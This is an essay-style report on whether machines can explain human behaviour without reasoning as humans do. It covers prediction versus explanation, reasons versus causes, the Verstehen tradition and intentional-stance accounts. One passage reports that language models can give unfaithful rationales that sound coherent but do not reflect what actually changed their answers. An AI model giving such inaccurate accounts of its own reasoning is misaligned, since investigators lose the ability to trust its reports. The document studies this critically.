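# Can machines explain behaviour to human investigators without reasoning as humans do?

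## What explaining behaviour involves

An explanation of behaviour is an account of why a person, an animal or a machine did what it did. Psychologists and economists look for such explanations professionally, and everyone else asks for and gives them every day. Until recently, people produced nearly all of them. Now large language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language) propose theories of how people choose, other programs reconstruct the rule behind a person's mistakes, and chatbots give accounts of their own answers. These programs may not think about reasons in anything like the way people do. Whether their accounts can still explain behaviour depends on what an explanation has to do, and on which reasoning has to be shared and between whom.

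In this report, the subject is the one whose behaviour needs explaining, the explainer is whoever produces the account, and the investigator is the human who asked the question and judges the answer. One person can hold two of these roles. Someone who explains their own conduct, for example, is both explainer and subject.

A hypothetical commuter can go home by the bridge, which takes 20 minutes on a clear evening, or by the river road, which takes 30. On a wet Tuesday she takes the river road. An investigator wants to know why and has a log of her last 200 trips.

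### Describing, predicting and explaining

The log is enough to describe her choice of route. She took the river road on 50 of the 200 evenings: 34 of the 40 wet ones and 16 of the 160 dry ones. It is also enough to predict that, if it rains tonight, there is an 85 per cent chance she will take the river road. But the investigator cannot tell from the description or the prediction why she turned off.

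In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) classifies statistical modelling by its purpose. Descriptive modelling summarises data compactly. Predictive modelling applies a model to data to predict new or future observations. Explanatory modelling tests causal claims about theoretical constructs, such as trust or impatience, that researchers can measure only indirectly. The same regression can serve all three purposes. Shmueli observes that social scientists who test causal theories almost always fit models of association to observational data, so the causal interpretation comes from the theory, not from the fitted equation.

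One might still hope that the best explanation and the best predictor would turn out to be the same model. They need not, and the reason is arithmetical. For a new case x, the expected squared error of a prediction splits into parts:

expected error = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂(x))

Var(Y) is noise, which would remain even if the modeller estimated the correct model perfectly. Bias comes from having the wrong model, and Var(f̂(x)) comes from estimating the model on a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain tries to reduce the bias, because a biased model misrepresents the theory, but for prediction the aim is to reduce the total error, even if that means accepting a wrong model whose few quantities can be estimated well from the data. With a log of only a dozen evenings, the rule "wet means river road" could easily predict better than a correct theory of the commuter that has six quantities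 to estimate.

Shmueli still considers prediction useful, because predictive tests let researchers compare rival theories and a strong predictor helps them estimate how much regularity is left to explain.

### Causes and reasons

The commuter herself would give a different kind of explanation, a reason. She would say that there was a queue on the bridge and that she can't stand sitting in traffic. The psychologist Bertram Malle built a framework for how people explain behaviour around the difference between reasons and other causes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review that draws on more than 250 social science publications, gives this framework a central place. According to the framework, people first sort behaviour into intentional and unintentional. They choose among several kinds of explanation for intentional behaviour and cite plain causes for unintentional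 behaviour.

| Kind of explanation | What the explainer cites | The commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The beliefs, desires and values in light of which the person acted | She thought the bridge had a queue and wanted to keep moving |
| Causal history of the reason | Background that led to the reason, such as personality, culture or unconscious motives | She is an impatient person |
| Enabling factor | Whatever allowed the intended action to succeed | The river road was open |
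| Mere cause (unintentional behaviour) | Physical, mechanical or habitual causes | She was tired and missed the turn for the bridge |

A reason is easy to confuse with its causal history. Knobe and Malle illustrate the difference with a mother, Jessie, who punishes her son. Jessie might well have thought that he broke the window and that she should therefore punish him. She is unlikely to have thought that she should punish him because she is a tyrant. Her tyrannical streak may explain the punishment well, even though it was not part of her reasoning.

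The difference between reason explanations and causal-history explanations matters for machines. A reason explanation presents the act as the subject saw it, and as something that made sense on those grounds. A causal-history explanation does neither, so, as Miller reports, the explainer need not take the subject's perspective to give one. People use causal-history explanations especially when they explain the behaviour of crowds. In one of the experiments that Miller reviews, participants tended to explain why all the shoppers in a department store had come by citing background facts, such as a sale, whereas for a group of friends they cited what the friends wanted. Behavioural scientists spend much of their time studying crowds. A fair amount of ordinary explanation of intentional action therefore doesn't require the explainer to see things from the subject's point of view.

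An explanation that gives reasons can also be one that gives causes. In an influential 1963 paper, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that reasons explain actions by causing them: a desire together with a belief brings the action about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* refines the idea of a reason with the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. In his own eyes, her infidelity moves him to act. Since there was no infidelity, his belief in it explains the killing, and nothing justifies it. Likewise, if the queue on the bridge had cleared before the commuter set off, the queue would still be what moved her in her own eyes, but her mistaken belief would explain the detour, and she would have had no good reason to make it. An investigator who asks for "her reason" could be asking what moved her, what explains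 the detour, or what justified it.

### A decision rule

Psychologists often want something more precise than a reason. Suppose the commuter checks her phone in the car park. If it shows a delay of more than five minutes on the bridge, she takes the river road. Otherwise she takes the bridge. This rule is a simple cognitive model if it is read as a claim about the steps she goes through. A cognitive model is a mathematical or computer model that states the mental steps by which people are thought to reach a response.

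The 85 per cent figure is useful for predicting tonight's behaviour. If the city widens the bridge so that rain no longer slows the traffic, the figure will become out of date, and the investigator could not have foreseen this from the figure alone. With the reason, the investigator can see why the detour made sense, object that the queue had gone, and guess that with no queue there would be no detour. The investigator still would not know how long the queue must be to prompt a detour.

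The investigator can use the rule to make calculations. When the delay is seven minutes, the bridge takes 27 minutes and the river road takes 30, but under the rule the traveller still takes the river road. So she adds three minutes to her journey to avoid standing still, which she may never have noticed herself. The rule doesn't explain why anyone would mind a queue that much.

Philosophers consider this sort of calculation important to understanding. According to *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (Khalifa, Islam and colleagues, 2022), nearly all of them agree that a person can have an accurate explanation without understanding it, for instance by having learned it by rote. Understanding also requires some ability to reason with the explanation, and the most prominent candidate is the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things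 had been different. An investigator who can recite the commuter's rule but cannot say what the commuter would do at a delay of four minutes does not understand the explanation.

### What people want from an explanation

Everyday explanations have features that a complete list of causes lacks. Miller's review finds that they are contrastive: people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unsaid. "Why did she take the river road?" could mean "rather than the bridge", which the queue at the bridge explains. It could also mean "rather than waiting at the office for an hour", which the queue doesn't explain, since it would have been an equally good reason to wait. Explanations are also selective, in that people pick one or two causes out of many, with predictable biases. They are social too, because an explainer passes on knowledge in something like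 a conversation and adapts it to what the other person seems to believe already. Miller adds that a statistical generalisation is an unsatisfying answer unless it comes with a causal explanation of the generalisation. For example, "She usually does when it rains" leaves open why she takes that road in the rain.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows that asking why an agent did one thing instead of another can shorten its explanation. A BDI agent is a program that acts on explicitly represented beliefs, desires and intentions, so its explanations can come directly from the structure that drives it. In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card in order to get coffee from the kitchen. When asked why it fetched the card, it gives six factors, including that a colleague is out of the office and that it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. When asked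 why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives only two factors, that it has a card and that it prefers using its own.

Winikoff showed 104 participants written scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They preferred the shorter, contrastive explanation in two of the six scenarios and the full one in another two, and had no significant preference in the rest. One likely reason for the mixed result is a badly chosen contrast. In a pancake scenario, the short explanation addressed why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip.

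All this applies only partly to science. Miller deliberately concentrates on everyday explanations of particular events, and some philosophers in the review deny that every why-question implies a contrast. Someone who is merely curious may want the whole causal chain, and so, often, does an investigator who wants to know how commuters in general choose their routes.

### Shared reasoning, and who has to share it

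Intersubjective reasoning, or shared reasoning, has three components. The first is taking another person's point of view. A colleague explaining a commuter's detour pictures the brake lights from her seat and sees why she would turn off. The second is having common standards for what counts as a reason. The colleague and the commuter agree that a queue is a reason for a detour and that the colour of the car in front is not. The third is answering challenges. If someone objects that the bridge was clear by six, the colleague either defends the explanation, for example by saying that the commuter's phone was showing old data, or drops it.

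The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made answerability the core of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he held that speakers tacitly commit themselves to justifying what they say if challenged, and that understanding an utterance means knowing what kinds of reasons the speaker could give for it.

Someone can easily have some of these components without the others. A statistician who defends the 85 per cent figure at a seminar answers challenges and shares the audience's standards of evidence, but never considers the driver's point of view. A con artist is very good at taking the victim's point of view but has no intention of answering for anything. "Does the machine share human reasoning?" is therefore several questions, and each can be asked about different pairs of parties.

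The question about explainer and subject is whether the explainer must be able to weigh a queue as the commuter does to produce an explanation of the detour. Malle's framework suggests that this isn't necessary for explanations that cite causal histories or mere causes. It seems harder to avoid for explanations that cite reasons, although a program could presumably find the five-minute threshold by searching thousands of candidate rules, without any idea of what makes a queue unpleasant.

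Explaining behaviour involves communicating an account to the investigator. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for explainable AI, points out that the recipient may interpret an account through a different framework from the one the analyst used to write it. An explainer who can take follow-up questions has a chance to notice the mismatch, but that chance is lost when the investigator receives only a printout. However, a printout may be enough for an investigator who can work through the what-if questions alone.

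Investigators draw on their own experience to understand a subject. Most have sat in traffic, so one who reads the bare rule recognises impatience in it, even if the explainer did nothing to convey it. This relation between investigator and subject is the main concern of the tradition of Verstehen (German for "understanding"), in which one grasps an action through the meaning it has for the person who acts. Habermas argues that social scientists must be "virtual participants" who judge whether the reasons they study are good, or else their interpretation suffers. The philosopher Thomas McCarthy objected that one can understand people's reasons while reserving judgment on them, even if recognising them as reasons takes some competence of one's own.

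The same case can therefore get opposite answers. A program that never took the commuter's point of view and cannot answer questions fails in relation to both her and the investigator, yet its rule may still let the investigator make sense of her. The answers also depend on the subject. If the subject is a rat, the investigator has little access to its point of view whoever the explainer is, but nobody concludes that rats' behaviour has no explanation. If a language model explains itself, it is both explainer and subject, and whether the investigator shares any standards with it is an open question.

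### Accepting an account and having grounds for it

Investigators accept an account when they believe it or rely on it and stop asking questions. They are warranted in accepting it when they have good grounds to think it true. Miller acknowledges that acceptance and warrant can differ. When the goal is to win someone's trust, a less likely but convincing explanation may serve the explainer better than the true cause. People also accept explanations for bad reasons. Khalifa and colleagues cite findings that irrelevant neuroscience can mislead laypeople about an explanation, and that people make worse predictions when they try to explain data with no real pattern.

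In Winikoff's experiment, the full and contrastive explanations came from the same underlying structure, and the contrastive ones were shorter because they left factors out, so the two were in effect equally true. Participants who read the contrastive versions trusted the systems more, by half a point on a five-point scale (3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot), but did not rate the explanations as better. In two of the six scenarios, people who got no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got the full one. Trust in a system is not quite the same as belief in an explanation of it, but if length alone can change trust, an investigator's satisfaction with an explanation is weak evidence that it is true.

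What counts as good grounds depends on the claim. If the commuter's rule is only meant to forecast what she does, success on new evenings is enough. If it is meant to state what went on in her head, it also has to be faithful, which means that what it cites must be what produced the behaviour. Suppose she tells a friend that she takes the river road for the view. This is believable and fits Tuesday's drive, but it is unfaithful if she would have turned off just the same in the dark. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), a study of language models in an affordable-housing experiment, warns that machines can give unfaithful accounts too. A model's rationale can be coherent and agree with its final answer even though the experimenters' own intervention had changed that answer. In both cases, the way to test the account is to remove what it cites, such as the view, and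 see whether the behaviour changes.

The available evidence often cannot settle which account is faithful, a problem called underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but the person could have bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or some other combination.

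The commuter's case is worse than the shopping bill, since more evenings of the same kind would not show which process she uses. Instead of using a threshold, she might count each minute of standing still as two minutes of driving and pick whichever route then comes out shorter. With a delay of d minutes, the bridge counts as 20 + 2d minutes and the river road as 30, so she takes the river road whenever d is more than 5. This is a different mental process, but it produces the same choices as long as the two clear-road times stay the same. If roadworks added four minutes to the river road, the threshold would still be five minutes, but the weighing would favour the river road only when the delay was more than seven. With a delay of six minutes, she would therefore take the river road if she used the threshold and the bridge if she weighed the minutes. Even this test depends on further assumptions,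 for instance that she looked at her phone and knew about the roadworks. If she takes the bridge, someone defending the threshold explanation can say that one of those assumptions was false.

Khalifa and colleagues describe two psychological theories of how people reason through syllogisms that predict much the same behaviour. One proposes separate mechanisms for form and content, and the other proposes picture-like mental models. Researchers used brain imaging to decide between them. Syllogisms with meaningful content activated language areas in the left hemisphere, while content-free ones activated spatial areas in the right, which seemed to favour separate mechanisms. Defenders of mental models disputed this interpretation of the scans.

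## Whether explaining human action requires shared reasoning

According to one tradition in the social sciences, explaining what people do requires being able to reason about it as they do. This implies that a program that found the commuter's threshold by brute search would not have explained her detour. The tradition took shape in Germany in the late nineteenth century, and its founders were thinking of historians and sociologists. An argument about outsiders has to be pieced together from what they and their successors wrote.

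### The case for the requirement

The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey drew the distinction from which the tradition starts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008), he thought the main task of the natural sciences was to find causal explanations based on laws, while the human sciences had to understand the structures and forces of human and historical life. He did not exclude causes from psychology or economics. In *The Rise of Hermeneutics* (1900), Dilthey starts from the claim that all action presupposes an understanding of other people, so he sees understanding as something people do before any science begins. He asks whether knowledge of individuals can be scientific at all.

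The sociologist Max Weber joined this understanding, or Verstehen, to causal explanation. In *Definition of Sociology*, he counts behaviour as action only in so far as the person attaches a subjective meaning to it. An observer can see directly that a man is chopping wood, but explaining the act requires placing it in the context of a motive, such as earning a wage, stocking up on firewood or working off a fit of rage. Without such a context, Weber writes, even the most exact regularity is an "incomprehensible statistical probability". The 85 per cent chance that the commuter takes the river road in the rain would be one example until someone gave the queue as the commuter's reason.

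Alfred Schutz, an Austrian philosopher and sociologist, wanted to give Weber's sociology a firmer foundation. As Eberle (2014) explains in *Methodological Implications of Phenomenological Life-World Analysis*, Schutz began from the fact that people have already interpreted the social world before scientists study it. Drivers, for example, have their own ideas of a jam or a short cut, and the scientist's concepts have to refer back to these. Schutz's postulate of adequacy therefore requires every term in a scientific model of action to be constructed so that, if someone in ordinary life acted as the model describes, the act "would be understandable for the actor himself as well as for his fellow-men" by the standards of common sense. The commuter's threshold meets this requirement, since she and other drivers would see the sense in it. A model on which she turns off whenever the date is a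 prime number would fail, however well it fitted the log.

The British philosopher Peter Winch gave a reason to expect outsiders to misunderstand what people's actions mean. In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), he argued that meaningful behaviour follows rules, and that a rule differs from a regularity because someone who follows a rule can make a mistake. Rules belong to a form of life, Ludwig Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared practices within which words and acts make sense. Winch's example is the parable of the Pharisee and the tax collector, who both go to the temple to pray, one boasting and the other begging for mercy. An observer cannot tell from their movements whether they are doing the same thing. The observer would have to know what counts as prayer, which is a religious question that the observer's own science cannot settle. Winch therefore thought that a sociologist is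 less like an engineer studying a machine than like an engineer trying to understand what other engineers are doing.

None of these writers combined the claims in quite this way, but together they make an argument:

1. An action is behaviour that has a meaning for the person who performs it.
2. To explain an action is to give that meaning.
3. The rules of a shared form of life determine what an act means and what counts as a reason for it.
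4. An explanation of an action must be one that the person who acted, and the people around them, could understand.
5. Only someone who takes part in reasoning under those rules can come up with such an explanation.
6. Therefore, an outsider to human reasoning cannot explain human action.

The first four claims concern actions and accounts of them. Only the claim about taking part concerns the explainer, so the conclusion depends on it. These writers defend that claim least, and Weber rejects something close to it.

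### Meaning and cause

The definition of action limits the argument's scope. Weber concedes that much behaviour, especially what people do out of tradition, lies on the border between meaningful action and mere reaction. He also lists fatigue, habituation, memory and differences in reaction time among the things that have no meaning in his sense and that a sociologist must accept as data. Psychologists study all of these. If the commuter misses the turn for the bridge because she is tired, there is no meaning to grasp, and the argument does not rule out an outsider explaining what happened. Weber even allowed that researchers might one day find that apparently meaningful conduct rests on uniformities nobody can understand in this way, though he thought the search had produced little so far.

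For behaviour that does have a meaning, an explanation usually has to give that meaning. The essay *What is "understanding social life"?* mentions two well-known cases, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's interpretation of the Balinese cockfight and the historian Robert Darnton's interpretation of a cat massacre by printers' apprentices in eighteenth-century Paris. The apprentices thought the killing was hilarious. A reader who doesn't know what cats meant to them, especially the cat belonging to their master's wife, can follow every event in the story and still not understand why they killed the cats.

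Weber insists, as his critics do, that giving a meaning is not enough. However clear an interpretation is, he regards it as only a "peculiarly plausible hypothesis" about the cause. People's conscious motives can hide the real ones even from themselves. Acts that look alike can come from different or opposite motives. People also often have conflicting impulses, all understandable, and nobody can estimate their relative strength until one wins. The commuter's dislike of queues and her wish to get home early are equally easy to understand, and on a wet Tuesday they conflict.

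Weber requires an interpretation to be adequate in two ways. It is adequate on the level of meaning when its parts fit together in a way that our habits of thought and feeling lead us to recognise as typical. It is causally adequate when, according to generalisations from experience, there is a probability that events will go the same way again. In his arithmetic example, the correct solution to a sum, by our norms of calculation, is adequate on the level of meaning. Causal adequacy concerns how likely somebody is to reach that solution, or a particular wrong one, given the errors people typically make.

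The evidence for the causal half varies widely. Gresham's law holds that undervalued coins disappear from circulation because people keep them and spend the others. This makes sense as rational conduct, and monetary statistics support it. The historian Eduard Meyer argued that the Greek victories over Persia at Marathon and elsewhere shaped the later culture of the West. The only direct check is to look at how the Persians behaved in places where they did win, such as Jerusalem and Egypt, and Weber thinks this will never be quite satisfactory. Meyer's theory therefore has to rely on its plausibility.

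If Weber is right, being an insider helps with half of the job, because an insider may see more quickly which motives would make sense. Finding out which motive was at work is ordinary causal inquiry, which requires comparing cases that differ only in that respect. An insider may even be at a disadvantage here. The essay on understanding social life raises the worry that interpretations confirm themselves, because the only evidence for a reading of a text or an action comes from inside it. An interpreter who finds the reading natural has little reason to look for a case that would contradict it.

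### Whether the explainer must take part

In 1948 the American sociologist Theodore Abel analysed what he called the operation of Verstehen. In his main example, the weather suddenly turns cold, and he sees a neighbour get up from his desk, chop some wood and light a fire. Abel understands this at once, and he thinks he does so in three steps. He imagines that the cold made the neighbour feel chilly and that a fire would make him feel warm, then links the two by a maxim from his own experience, that people who feel cold look for warmth. None of these steps tests whether the link is real. The neighbour might have been expecting a guest who likes an open fire. Abel concluded that the operation relieves our puzzlement and supplies hunches but adds no knowledge, since the observer already had the maxim. He also concluded that, from the standpoint of Verstehen alone, any possible connection is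 as certain as any other.

The philosopher Carl Hempel had reached a similar view in 1942. He thought that a historian who imagines being in someone else's place may find a useful hypothesis, but that the explanation depends on whether the general laws behind it are true. The exercise is also unnecessary, since a historian who cannot feel what it was like to be a paranoid ruler may still be able to explain the ruler's acts from the principles of abnormal psychology. De Regt and Höhl, reviewing Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, count Hempel among the earlier philosophers who dismissed understanding itself as an uninteresting psychological by-product of explanation. Many philosophers now disagree, including de Regt, who holds that what matters is whether scientists can use a theory. But one can find understanding interesting and still accept what Abel and Hempel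 said about hypotheses. If empathy only suggests hypotheses, an explainer who finds them by brute search loses nothing, as long as somebody tests the results.

Winch replies persuasively that no one can test a hypothesis about why people pray, insult each other or break promises until someone has identified the prayers, insults and promises. Only the participants' own rules determine which acts count as which. Hempel's laws apply to acts only after they have been classified in this way. A program with only recordings of bodily movements might find thousands of regularities without ever identifying an insult.

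This shows that sorting actions into kinds requires knowledge of the rules. The explainer need not have that knowledge, because the investigator can do the sorting and hand over the results. Very little knowledge is needed to sort the commuter's evenings by route, bridge or river road, but sorting a family's remarks at dinner into jokes and reproaches takes a great deal. A person can also apply a rule without living by it. An anthropologist who has never prayed can learn to tell a prayer from a recitation well enough for believers to accept the judgment.

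Weber would agree. He calls being able to put oneself in the actor's place a great help but "not an essential condition", and repeats the saying that "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar". He holds that our understanding is most certain when someone chooses suitable means to an end, and somewhat less certain when they make mistakes we might make ourselves. Ultimate values very different from our own can be so hard to enter into that we can grasp them only intellectually, or must simply accept them as given and work out the rest of the action from there. An atheist sociologist who studies a hermit may be in that position, and an outsider to human reasoning would be in it more often. It would have to accept the commuter's dislike of standing still as a brute fact, but could then work out her route as well as anyone.

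Perhaps Verstehen also includes something the points above leave out, an understanding of persons that differs in kind from the understanding of planets. Khalifa (2019), in *Is Verstehen Scientific Understanding?*, uses examples from educational psychology and anthropology to challenge this idea. He argues that, at least on the face of it, Verstehen has to meet the conditions that recent philosophical accounts set for understanding in the natural sciences. In his own account, as the New Books Network summarises it, understanding depends on knowing an explanation and improves as one compares plausible alternatives and rejects some of them. An investigator who uses roadworks on the river road to decide whether the commuter follows a threshold or weighs up minutes is comparing alternatives in this way, and could do the same with a migrating bird. The two kinds of understanding could meet the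 same conditions without being identical, since Verstehen might require something more. But those who say it does need to explain what that is and what goes wrong with an explanation that lacks it.

One possible answer is empathy, of which Turner (2019) gives a deflationary account in *Verstehen Naturalized*. He describes Verstehen as a natural process that involves the brain, probably in complicated ways, and warns against making a mystery of it. He also resists treating it as part of the general topic of mind reading. He reads Weber, the sociologist Georg Simmel and the philosopher Edith Stein as describing how people get around in the social world by sorting others into types, using rules of thumb and recognising patterns in situations. Turner suggests that this kind of recognition, which the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou has studied, is enough for what social science needs to explain.

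If Turner is right, taking part in human reasoning is a matter of degree and is not in principle limited to human beings. That weakens the argument against machines, but it does not show that every machine that finds patterns can take part, because people learn the relevant patterns by living among other people. A program might learn some of them second-hand, from what millions of drivers have written about traffic. Whether today's language models have done so is a disputed empirical question.

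### Explanations in the form of reasons

Other philosophers ask what form an explanation in terms of reasons must take and what it must do, and they leave open who or what can give one.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance relies on its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance relies on what its parts are for, whatever they are made of. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. One works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will do what is rational given those. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. An opponent who assumes that it knows the position and wants to win can rank the 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst and expect one of the top few, without knowing anything about the code. Dennett calls anything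 usefully predictable in this way an intentional system, and he has no further test for whether its beliefs are real.

Someone who uses the intentional stance doesn't have to want what the subject wants. For example, a vegetarian can work out which cut of meat a careful shopper will buy. In *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, Ross (2025) argues that the stance offers the best defence of the core method of mainstream microeconomics, attributing preferences to people based on their choices.

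The explainer still needs to share some of the driver's reasoning, though. To work out what a rational driver would do about a queue, it needs standards for what counts as a good reason, and its prediction will succeed only if those standards are roughly the driver's own. It also has to keep track of what she knows and wants, which is a limited form of taking her point of view. It doesn't need to know what a traffic jam feels like, and it never has to answer a challenge. How much rationality an interpreter must assume is disputed. In the Wason selection task, many people make the wrong choice about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, yet we still attribute beliefs to them. Datteri (2026) notes that this has led to a debate over whether everyday mind reading relies on the intentional stance or on a folk psychology that does not require the assumption of rationality.

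In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli uses Dennett's idea to say when an explanation is good enough. He considers programs that make decisions about people, such as a neural network that scores prisoners for parole, where the person receiving the explanation wants to know whether the decision was justified. Zerilli argues that an explanation is often sufficient for this purpose if it has an intentional structure, meaning that it cites something like beliefs and desires, and tracks the system's behaviour well enough to predict its outputs much better than chance.

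The structure makes the explanation short enough to use. When a council bans tall buildings, hearing that the council believes the ban will protect the local parks would help residents far more than seeing scans of the councillors' brains during the vote. Prediction provides a way to check whether the reasons someone cites were really at work, because if they were, one should be able to predict the same outcome from them if events ran again. Neither the structure nor prediction is enough by itself. Zerilli says that someone who simulates an agent in full detail may predict everything it does and be no closer to knowing why.

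Zerilli's best example is a program that told wolves from huskies. Researchers found that it relied on snow in the background, because the wolves in its training pictures had mostly stood in snow. Zerilli restates this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf, together with the observation that this picture has snow in it. That is enough for anyone to see that the reason is bad and dismiss the verdict, although they have learned almost nothing about the network's calculations.

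Zerilli argues that since we judge human decisions by the reasons people give, without asking for an account of their neurons, it would be odd to ask for more from a machine that does a human's job. The argument seems to extend easily to machines that explain human behaviour, since on this view an explanation is good if it has certain features, whatever its origin. At one point he even allows that an explanation need not refer to beliefs or desires if it is as brief and predictive as one that does.

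Zerilli acknowledges, however, that the explanation may be highly idealised and need not represent the inner states it appears to describe. For example, if a parole program uses a prisoner's age and criminal record but not race, and both are correlated with race, he grants that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading. He still thinks it valuable if it predicts the scores, and a lawyer challenging the program might agree. But for an investigator who wants to know how the program works, or how a person does, such an explanation is unfaithful. Zerilli himself says that people need deeper accounts when they want to control a system, repair it or understand it in general, and most scientists who study behaviour want general understanding. The threshold and weighing-of-minutes explanations of the commuter have the same intentional structure, since in both she believes there is a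 delay and wants to avoid standing still. They also track her behaviour equally well up to the day of the roadworks. Zerilli's two conditions therefore cannot distinguish them, even though they are different theories of what she does in the car park.

Shea's *Representation and Agency* describes a similar division over whether AI systems are agents. Some philosophers, often inspired by Dennett, look for a certain pattern of behaviour, while others require real internal representations that the system uses to calculate. An account that gives reasons may satisfy the first group, but the second may still need evidence about what goes on inside the system.

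The philosophers of language Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever doubt that we should look inside a neural network to explain what it does. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they imagine a woman called Lucie whose mortgage application fails because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's 150,000 or so connections and lets her watch the numbers pass through them, but she understands the decision no better. Cappelen and Dever point out that people have always explained and justified their own and each other's actions without knowing anything about the neural networks in their heads. They infer that explanation doesn't require knowledge of the inner computation, and they find it very tempting to conclude that such knowledge is also irrelevant.

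People can surely explain human action without neuroscience, but a follower of Winch could accept this and reply that they have relied instead on living with one another, and so know as participants how people argue, excuse themselves and change their minds. Because every human explainer has had this common life, their success without brain scans can't show that an explainer could do without it.

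Cappelen and Dever's theory of meaning offers a partial answer. "Without content, there are no reasons," they write, so a system's output must mean something before the system can give a reason. The 550 means that Lucie is a poor credit risk mostly because of facts outside the network. Human assessors scored the old cases on which the programmers trained it, and the bank uses its output as a credit score. On this view, a machine's outputs can get their meaning from a human practice even if its calculations resemble nothing that people do. SmartCredit has a place in the form of life of bankers and borrowers, though it cannot discuss a loan with either. That might be enough for it to produce meaningful accounts, but Cappelen and Dever say they have shown only how the system can make a claim, and have not given Lucie a justification for it.

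Cappelen and Dever also consider a view on which the output has no content and serves only as evidence, as a light on a reliable detector is evidence of a stop sign. This view would suit Abel and Hempel. A program prints "5", and the investigator turns it into the hypothesis that the commuter tolerates five minutes of delay, then tests that hypothesis. Cappelen and Dever are sceptical because the detector may be responding to some obscure property that accompanied stop signs in the training pictures but no longer accompanies them when someone adds a few pieces of tape. A hypothesis about behaviour is less exposed to this problem than a detector's verdict, since the investigator can test it on new evenings without relying on the program.

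### Behaviour that reasons do not explain

All these positions assume that there are reasons to find. Weber had a method for cases where reasons explain only part of what happened. To analyse a panic on the stock exchange, he would first work out what traders would have done if they had been perfectly rational, and then use fear to explain how their actual behaviour differed. He insisted that this was a convenience and did not mean that people are mostly rational.

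Knowing when to stop looking for reasons altogether is harder, and anthropologists have long argued about it. The Azande of central Africa consulted an oracle by giving poison to chickens, and some of their beliefs about witchcraft seemed contradictory to a European visitor. In a 1964 paper, Winch objected that visitors who press the contradiction are judging the Azande by the standards of a theory, when the Azande had no interest in building one. His opponents thought that with enough of this charity, an interpreter could make anything seem rational.

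Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, extend this dispute to language models, which often behave impressively and sometimes very strangely. They argue that the pragmatic and pluralist approaches social scientists developed for other cultures also help with the models, including in deciding whether to call behaviour irrational and explain it in non-rational terms. A pluralist investigator doesn't commit in advance to a single kind of explanation. Suppose a chatbot picks a different answer when the same options appear in a different order. An investigator could look for a consideration that makes the first option seem better, or could attribute the change to position, as a psychologist attributes a slow response late at night to fatigue. If reordering the options shifts the answers in the same direction whatever the topic, the second approach explains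 more of the behaviour with fewer assumptions.

The same decision comes up with human subjects, and it affects how much an outsider is missing. When a non-rational explanation is better, nobody can share the subject's reasoning, because there was none of the relevant kind, and a sympathetic human explainer may wrongly supply a reason where there was only a habit. Winch's concern still applies in borderline cases. An outsider may call something an error because it doesn't know the rule the subject was following, and an unfamiliar rule and a malfunction can look much the same from the data alone.

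### What Schutz's postulate requires, and of whom

The requirement that people be able to understand an explanation of what they did still stands. Schutz makes it a condition on the terms of the model, so that the modelled act must be understandable to the person who acts and to that person's fellows. The condition doesn't restrict how the scientist arrives at the model. Schutz's scientist is a "disinterested observer" who stands outside the situation, sets aside personal history and concerns, and constructs a homunculus, an artificial person with typical motives. Schutz accepts even supply and demand curves, provided that someone can trace them back, when necessary, to what the buying and selling meant to the buyers and sellers.

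Passing the test is not evidence that a model is true. In 1943 Schutz still required models to be compatible with all of our everyday and scientific experience. Eberle points out that the final wording drops this condition and requires only that the act would be understandable if someone performed it. Weber's causal check is gone too. The economist Fritz Machlup, who was close to Schutz, concluded that the basic assumptions of economics need no independent empirical verification as long as we can understand them in the way we understand other people's actions. By that standard, the claim that the commuter takes the river road for the view is adequate even if she would have turned onto it in the dark, because other drivers would accept the claim, though without good grounds. Eberle therefore proposes a stricter version, in which an account is completely adequate only when it captures the meaning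 the action actually had for the actor. He regards this as an ideal that nobody fully attains.

A defender of shared reasoning could argue that Schutz left the explainer out because he assumed the explainer was human. He regarded everyday life as the unquestioned ground of all the sciences. *The Phenomenon of Common Sense and the Thinking of Alfred Schutz* quotes his description of Verstehen as the form in which "common-sense thinking takes cognizance of the social cultural world". A scientist can set everyday concerns aside and return to them later, but a program with no everyday life can do neither.

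This is probably a fair account of what Schutz assumed. It makes common sense a very good resource for finding adequate models, but the test still applies to the models rather than to those who make them. A program could generate ten thousand rules, most of them nonsense to any driver, and the commuter and her colleagues could throw out the ones they couldn't follow. The remaining rules would satisfy the postulate as fully as a rule proposed by a sociologist who had driven the river road for years. Someone needs common sense to apply the test, but that can be the investigator or the commuter herself.

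Eberle's stricter version comes closer to constraining the explainer, because it requires someone to find out what the detour meant to this particular driver, beyond giving a sensible rule. The commuter might read the rule and reply that she doesn't care about the minutes and turns off because the brake lights give her a headache. An explainer who can take up the correction will revise the account, but if the explainer is a program that cannot, the investigator has to revise it.

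## Whether intelligibility depends on the audience rather than the explainer

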